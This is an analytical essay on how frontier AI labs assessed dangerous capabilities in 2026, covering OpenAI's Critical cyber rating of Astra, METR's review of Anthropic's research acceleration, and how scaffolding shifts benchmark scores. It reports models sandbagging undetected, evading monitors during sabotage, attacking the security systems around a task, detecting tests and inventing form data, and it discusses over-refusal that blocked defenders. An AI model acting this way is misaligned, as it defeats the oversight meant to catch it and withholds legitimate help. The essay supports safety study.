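OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

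OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, including during training. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let work continue wherever it met the new requirements.

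Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a larger slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack and did not result from the alarm about Astra. The alarm led OpenAI to add monitoring of all Astra's tool use, and it was one reason a significant number of research jobs were still on hold on 18 August.

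The monitoring system follows the same rule as the alarm, on a small scale. When it raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

Meanwhile OpenAI gathered evidence for a firmer answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected the score overstated Astra's ability, because the model could have seen the flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed with the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June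 and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's security experts then set Astra to work on two pieces of real software, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 AI assistants working in parallel. They supervised for safety and checked the results but offered no ideas, because the Critical level concerns what a model can do without human intervention. Within 12 hours, Astra found a way to take over the operating system. It needed 29 hours for the browser, and the experts then discovered that their copy lacked some protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

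Other tests also showed a large gain over Sol. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two in this table.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what compiled programs do without their source code (up to four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
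| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Irregular's findings were less clear-cut, as it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The successes that OpenAI's own experts saw count for more than these failures, because a model that breaks into a hardened browser shows that it can. But one way of reaching the Critical level is to defeat "many" hardened critical systems, and the experts reported on two targets. OpenAI had to judge whether those two, together with Irregular's findings on less protected products, were enough.

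OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the alarm. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards that came with the release, including stronger resistance to jailbreaks and live monitoring of the model's actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubt, and it was using Astra internally during that time. If the company had waited for proof, the extra monitoring and isolation might have started 25 days later. The real difference was probably smaller, because OpenAI was already improving its security after the Hugging Face attack.

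Researchers cannot estimate how often such alarms are false from a single alarm that turned out to be right. They would need many cases, including some in which later tests cleared the model. OpenAI also confirmed its alarm largely with tests it chose and ran itself. No one can know whether Astra would have done harm in August without the added safeguards.

The alarm may even have come too late. OpenAI rated Sol High, one level below Critical, when the model helped to attack Hugging Face in July. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and the July attack somewhat resembled that. This does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged Sol, because an unreleased model played a key part and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. But someone who looked only at how OpenAI handled Astra would overlook the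 possibility that OpenAI should have raised the alarm about Sol, the model before it.

### What Google could not rule out

Google used similar words for a weaker claim when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Zvi, reviewing the 217-page safety report, quotes its summary, in which Google writes that it could not rule out the model "approaching" three levels if it ran without safeguards:

- Cyber Uplift Level 1, a Critical Capability Level at which a model could give significant help to people attempting high-impact cyberattacks.
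- CBRN Uplift Level 1, also a Critical level, but only for biological information that could contribute to severe harm.
- Stealth and Situational Awareness, one of the newer Tracked levels for less severe harms, at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight.

OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had already reached a threshold. Google was unsure whether Argon was getting close to one, so Argon could still be some way below all three. The levels also differ in kind, since Google's cyber level concerns help for human attackers, while OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks that a model carries out without human intervention. The two announcements are therefore not evidence that Argon is as capable as Astra.

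The summary mentions no such doubt about manipulation or AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is firmer on research, stating that the company saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it. Google responded to its doubts with new safeguards and a system for monitoring AI agents.

One reason to doubt Argon's results was that it detected tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and Zvi could not tell how much this had affected them. If a model detects that it is being tested, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, so the developer needs a larger safety margin before ruling that capability out.

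### Doubt that never ends

Critics ask how any model could pass if every test gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that evaluations give lower bounds but objects that their purpose is to find an upper bound. A company that can't find one will have to say it "cannot rule out" dangerous capabilities in every capable model, and the phrase will no longer distinguish one model from another.

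OpenAI's decisions on biology give some support to this worry. Its *GPT-5* system card repeated the company's precautionary decision on ChatGPT Agent in almost the same words. In September 2026, nearly 14 months after the ChatGPT Agent decision, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology "precautionarily" and writing that laboratory studies might change its mind. Astra passed the warning score on three of the four biology tests for that level. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. As more tests reach that point, developers will find it harder to clear a model.

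Developers still clear some models. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on the same day that it took precautions with Opus 4. OpenAI found Astra below High for AI self-improvement and below Critical for biology. For the biology finding, it used four tests of the skills needed to design new biological agents, and Astra scored below the warning level on all four. For example, it scored 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600 on predicting how changes to a virus's outer shell would affect its assembly, and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on a test of which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter.

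These findings keep "cannot rule out" from applying to everything, but they depend on the kind of reasoning that the precautionary view distrusts. OpenAI treated its scores as lower bounds and still concluded from four low ones that Astra was not Critical. It gave no figure for the ability its tests might have missed, and an allowance of 14% would have raised the virus-shell result above its warning score. The company also found the warning scores hard to set, and for three of the four it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts. "Cannot rule out" would have a more definite meaning if developers announced the size of their allowance before seeing the results.

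Frequent alarms are also not necessarily false. If most new frontier models really can help novices with biology, then a High label is correct for each, and the useful question is which models are approaching Critical.

### The cost to legitimate users

People who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as people who attack them, so a safeguard against attackers also obstructs defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions will stop some legitimate security work, and warned users that its monitors might interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long ones.

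OpenAI measured how its safeguards affected defenders. In one set of tasks, Astra had to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The programme therefore removes most of the burden on approved defenders, but other defenders get almost none of this help. The safeguards had a much smaller effect in biology, where Astra wrongly refused about 2% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

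An over-cautious safeguard against cyberattacks can hinder efforts to stop one, as happened during the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the company tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the intrusion, but they refused, and it turned to an open Chinese model instead.

Supporters of the precautionary view answer that companies can aim safeguards narrowly and loosen them as evidence comes in. Anthropic limited its classifiers to a small range of biological material, OpenAI plans to admit more defenders to Daybreak Blue over time, and both describe their measures as adjustable. This answer is weaker when the doubt is never resolved, as with OpenAI's biology label, because users then bear a supposedly temporary burden indefinitely.

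### Companies judging their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. The full report on those safeguards is not public. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the publication Transformer's complaint that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch objects that outsiders cannot disprove a company's claim to have met OpenAI's High standard for security.

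A standard based on doubt makes this problem worse in one respect. Outsiders can examine a claim that a model broke into a browser much more easily than a claim about whether a company is confident enough to rule something out. ChatGPT Agent and o3 received different labels for similar results, and an outsider could not have predicted those labels from the scores alone.

Companies can also change their rules. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The new version may well be stricter, but the company was revising its rules while applying them to a model it wanted to sell.

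Zvi sees a general move towards basing decisions on an overall impression of many tests. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the major companies' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

To its credit, OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them. It delayed a major product by weeks and restricted a cybersecurity feature, even though Forlini describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue for the company. Outside organisations, including Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also tested the model. They could check parts of OpenAI's reasoning, but they had no power to raise the alarm themselves or to delay the release.

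### Release at the highest level

OpenAI released Astra two days after saying that the model had reached Critical, the highest level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it requires such safeguards during development too. The classification did lead to more monitoring, tighter security and restricted access, though some critics think the release makes it look like a formality.

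The harder problem is that OpenAI required less certainty about the safeguards than about the model. It acted in August because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. It went ahead in September because it believed its safeguards were sufficient, a weaker claim than having ruled out their failure. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of capability, since a red team that fails to break them may not have tried the right approach. In one set of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. There are further layers of protection if a refusal fails, but the evidence for each is similar.

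OpenAI's own findings give particular reason to doubt monitoring, which relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had limited time and did not test whether Astra can actually do so.

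OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra misbehaves less without such instructions. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as a shortcut. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

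## The view that wider evidence and judgement should decide

OpenAI cautioned about Astra that a clean record in tests does not show how the model will behave elsewhere, and the same caution applies to tests of ability. Some people conclude that no test score should settle whether a model is dangerous, however hard the testers worked to get it. Their first reason is that a test simplifies the world, where harm also depends on who uses the model and how well institutions and targets defend themselves. Their second is that a developer has a lot of evidence besides test scores, such as what its staff see when they use the model, and someone has to weigh it all together.

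A person can accept either reason without the other. For example, someone might want far more realistic tests but also want a fixed rule that leaves little room for judgement in acting on the results.

### What a score leaves out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made an early version of the argument from validity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But attackers are not limited to the problems in that set, and a real network may be open to an attack that the question writers never thought of.

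Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers who can outdo every relevant attacker could, in principle, establish whether people can misuse a current model. But they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important routes to harm, and they describe dangers that more thorough testing would not find. Testers can only look for abilities that someone has imagined, and a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that no human had. Even if a red team outmatches human attackers, its results are weak evidence about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person managed to bring out. Such a model could do harm during training or while the company is using it internally.

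They also doubt the early warnings that company policies rely on. An alert threshold works only if a weaker form of the dangerous ability appears first and leaves time to react, but a single breakthrough could bring both forms at once. Even when the weaker form comes first, testers may miss it. Suppose they test every t months and the warning period between the weaker form and the dangerous one lasts g months. If g is at least t, a test always falls within the period. If g is shorter, and the period is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance that a test falls within it is g/t. With tests every six months, an eight-month warning period always includes a test. If AI progress doubled in speed and the period shrank to four months, testers would miss it a third of the time.

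Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. If a task is specified precisely enough for a computer to grade, a company can also train a model on tasks just like it, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give a similar warning in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A low score may come from an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots.

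### Trying the task in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues propose adding what they call open-world evaluations. In these, researchers pick one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, and have the model attempt them in a real setting, usually with live websites and real people. They state beforehand what ability a success would demonstrate, and do dry runs to find faults in the set-up. During the run they may help the model past incidental obstacles, but they record each time they step in and why. Afterwards they read the logs of what the model did, and publish them along with the cost.

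In their first such evaluation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. Publishing an app requires security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The researchers gave the model a scaffold called OpenClaw, a virtual Mac and the accounts it needed. They also told it that this was an evaluation, because they reasoned that success would demonstrate the ability whether or not the model knew it was being tested.

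The model took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the model lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

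The logs show that the model made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking the researchers for theirs, which a pass mark would have hidden. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing. A test with a simulated reviewer could have measured how well the model fills in forms, but not what Apple's real reviewers would let through. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because others might use the same method to flood the store with spam.

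Real settings may also become more useful as models get better at recognising artificial ones. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models increasingly told the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.

But one successful run is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method can't rank models, and that another team repeating the task might get a different result. A failed run would not show that a model can't do the task either, so the method improves the lower bound on a model's ability but doesn't supply the upper bound that Barnett and Thiergart say is missing.

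The method is also hardest to use where the potential harm is greatest. In biology, researchers still have to rely on substitutes, such as trials in which people use a model to help with safe laboratory work.

Kapoor and colleagues value these demonstrations partly because a new ability usually takes time to spread, which gives institutions a chance to become more resilient. They suggest, for example, that evidence of models finding security flaws could prompt the operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence. If they did, the same model would become less dangerous with no change in its abilities, and a capability threshold would not reflect this. How much a developer can rely on this effect depends on whether defenders move faster than attackers, which is also uncertain.

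### What goes into an overall assessment

Developers already use much more than test scores. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the evidence behind Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic ran its own tests of AI research skills, looked for signs that its research was speeding up, and surveyed staff about their use of the model. It published much of this evidence only in summary.

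One reason to consider wider evidence is that the tests are nearing the limit of what they can measure. A critic whom wunan quotes on LessWrong, an online forum, made this point about a system card in which a developer reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

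A developer can also draw evidence from its own use of a model. Anthropic grades its AI research work on a scale from tasks with no AI involvement to tasks that AI does entirely alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share in which Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. These figures come from real work, but there is no standard method for producing them, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI grade work that AI produced.

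Staff judgement has proved much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up half of a project twelvefold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

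People also overestimate their own gains. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated, with low confidence, that the true figure was closer to 1.55. METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the staff survey had problems with its sample size and question framing, and METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

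### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment so far concerns Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

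METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which rose at a fairly steady rate before October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, but METR could include models that the company had not released.

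| Evidence | Speed-up | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Staff polls on their own productivity | About 12 | None |
| Index of test scores, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | None |
| Index of test scores, with unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Taken literally, that estimate means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

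The threshold, a factor of 2, lies within both ranges in the table. The index alone therefore could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, and METR had to weigh the index against the interviews and everything else it saw. METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, if AI is taking over more research tasks and speeding up progress further. METR's staff did not all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

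Readers cannot repeat this weighing themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

When Anthropic told investors five days later that it had met the threshold, it was relying on progress it expected, not progress it had observed. A test can only measure a model that exists, but a company using its overall judgement can anticipate a doubling and strengthen its protections beforehand. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development by the time it reached this point. But a company's expectations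 are even harder for outsiders to check than its test results.

### Evidence that comes too late

Wider evidence takes time to gather, and much of it exists only once people are using the model. METR published a review of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack probably revealed more about the model than most tests could, but it came too late to inform the decision on whether to release Sol.

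Reviews of company reports can come even later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that finding on 5 November, almost four months later. Bengio and colleagues, who write an international report on AI safety, started publishing updates between editions because a yearly report could not keep up.

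Supporters can reply that the assessment can continue after release. A developer can make a provisional decision and revise it as evidence comes in, much as advocates of thorough testing propose to rerun their tests. Revising the decision, like repeating the tests, fails once the weights are public, and it may also fail if the model does its damage inside the company.

### Who does the judging

Overall judgement also gives discretion to a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on wording. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true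 figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It therefore had a stake in the wording, and it chose the more reassuring of two honest descriptions, though this does not show that money influenced the choice.

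Zvi distrusts this kind of discretion in any company that only wants to look safe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times. Without the analysis, readers cannot tell how much weight to give the finding.

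Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to let the company alone decide which evidence to withhold.

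Independent review is the main answer to companies' conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its reviewers rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report and criticised the August one. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. They found more in a later exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

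The terms of these reviews still favour the companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they relied solely on the company's internal report. McCandlish points to outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed in the company. This would give reviewers a closer view, but none of these arrangements allows them to stop a release.

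Publishing the reasoning, including disagreements, is another safeguard. A company that states which evidence changed its view, and by how much, makes it easier for others to find a mistake. After METR's assessment appeared, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, a firmer view than the company had expressed. Readers could compare the two positions because Anthropic had published a numerical threshold.

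In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them about their own pace. The difference between the two versions of the August report is one good answer. But his complaint also exposes a weakness in expert judgement, because experts can get the answer wrong even when independence removes a motive for doing so. By his account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

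### What would prove each view wrong

Someone who thinks thorough testing can rule out a danger should change their mind if a model passes such testing and a weaker attacker then uses it to cause the harm. The testing would have to include what this view requires, which is fine-tuning, a red team stronger than the attackers and a stated safety margin. The attacker would also have to use methods available at the time of the test, since people who hold this view already call for new tests when methods improve. A single failure might be the fault of a careless team, but several would show that fine-tuning does not reliably bring out what a model can do.

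A long record of false alarms would weaken the case for letting unresolved doubt trigger precautions. Later tests would have to show that most of the flagged models lacked the suspected capabilities, and the burden on users would have to outweigh the harm that the safeguards could plausibly have prevented. This second condition is hard to establish, because an attack that a safeguard prevents may leave no trace. The view would also be no help in making decisions if every new model raised the same doubt and nothing ever resolved it.

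The case for wider evidence and judgement would fail if a simple rule did better. Researchers could check whether a cut-off score that the developer had fixed in advance matched later evidence about past models more often than the developer's overall assessment did. They could also give two review teams the same confidential evidence and have them work separately. If the teams regularly disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, the decision would depend on who was judging. Both checks require assessments that can be scored, so developers and reviewers would have to state the probability that a model has crossed each threshold before they learn how it behaves in use.

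## How much software scaffolding changes measured capability

All three views depend on how much better a model could do with better scaffolding, the software around it, because that determines how far anyone can trust a low score. Researchers have measured how scaffolding affects scores on many tests, and found differences ranging from undetectable to 30 percentage points or more.

### Three scaffolds, step by step

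Suppose a user asks how many more visitors a museum had last year than the year before, and the figures are in two annual reports online.

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and chooses its next action. To calculate the difference between figures in two years' reports, for example, it finds the first report, notes the number, finds the second, subtracts and submits its answer. The scaffold doesn't require a full plan or check the model's work, so the model may not notice if it opens the report for the wrong year.

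In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles with different instructions. The planner writes a short list of steps but cannot use tools. The actor uses tools to carry out the steps and submits an answer. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If not, the rater gives a reason, the planner revises the list and the actor tries again. The rater might notice that a figure came from the wrong year, but it could also make the same mistake, because it is the same model as the actor.

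A planner-then-executor scaffold has only two stages. The model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. The same model then carries out the plan, starting from a fresh prompt that contains it. There is no rater, and the planner never revises the plan, so if the plan assumes that both reports are online and one is not, the executor has to improvise.

A scaffold also determines which tools the model has and how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) it may use. On long tasks, the scaffold may replace early parts of the conversation with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

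### One model, three scores

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared these three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under each scaffold, each model had three attempts at 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

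The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2. Where there are two figures, the first counts as wrong any run ended by one particular software fault, and the second excludes those runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 / 51 | 22 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 / 74 | 60 / 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 / 84 | 66 / 82 |
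| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The largest gap between scaffolds for one model is 28 points, with Opus scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. The 84% excludes runs that crashed. When Claude models fetched web pages under the two planning scaffolds, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, which ended the run. This did not happen under the other scaffolds. With planner-actor-rater, Opus answered correctly in 180 of the 215 runs that did not crash this way. Counting the 43 crashed runs as failures lowers its score to 70% (180 of 258) and the gap to 14 points.

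Leaving out the 43 questions assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if the fault mostly affected hard questions that needed a lot of browsing. If Opus had answered all 43 correctly, the gap would be 31 points. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the higher figures are more relevant because a determined attacker would fix the fault or work around it. Under METR's guidelines, such failures would count as spurious for the same reason.

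The scaffolds also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools but ran ReAct in its standard form, with a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor the other two had. Some of Opus's 28 points may therefore come from the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of design more cleanly. The next table gives the gaps in percentage points, excluding the crashed runs.

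| Model | Level 1, all three scaffolds | Level 1, same tools | Level 2, all three scaffolds | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffold. The differences in sensitivity between models were statistically significant, but not in the predicted direction. Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap of all at Level 2, and Starace rejected the prediction.

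The comparison with equal tools fits the prediction better. Haiku, the weakest model, did about 25 points worse with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater at both levels, while Sonnet and Opus hardly changed. Gemini was an exception, with an 11-point difference at Level 2. Opus may therefore have been more sensitive to its tools than to the design of the loop. An attacker can choose both, so the full gap still matters to a tester. But the experiment is weak evidence that stronger models benefit more from elaborate designs.

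All the models ran with reasoning mode off, so they did not work through a problem at length before each response. Starace had planned to turn it on but found the costs unpredictable. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, because a separate planning stage may supply some of the thinking that a reasoning model does anyway. People who want the most from a model will normally turn reasoning on.

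ReAct made the most tool calls but was not the best scaffold. At Level 2, it averaged 22 calls per run, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. In runs with a tool error, ReAct still reached a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination at Level 2 and also the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. Planner-then-executor was the best scaffold for Gemini but the worst for Haiku.

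### Whether better scaffolds still help

In March 2024, METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks to measure the effect of scaffolds separately from that of training. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold. OpenAI's further training raised this by 26 percentage points, to about 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. This brought the score to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds, one of them a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

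METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Results with the next generation of models were less reassuring. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems. It scored about 33%, while the same model with the best public scaffold scored 62.2%. Leading scaffolds tended to use more computing and contained advice specific to the test, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

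The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked the same kind of gap over time. On SWE-bench, the difference between the best outside scaffold and a minimal ReAct loop reached almost 40% in late 2024 and later showed signs of narrowing. AISI could not tell why. Scaffolds may have become less important, the models may have been too close to the maximum score for a scaffold to add much, or scaffold developers may not yet have caught up with the newest models.

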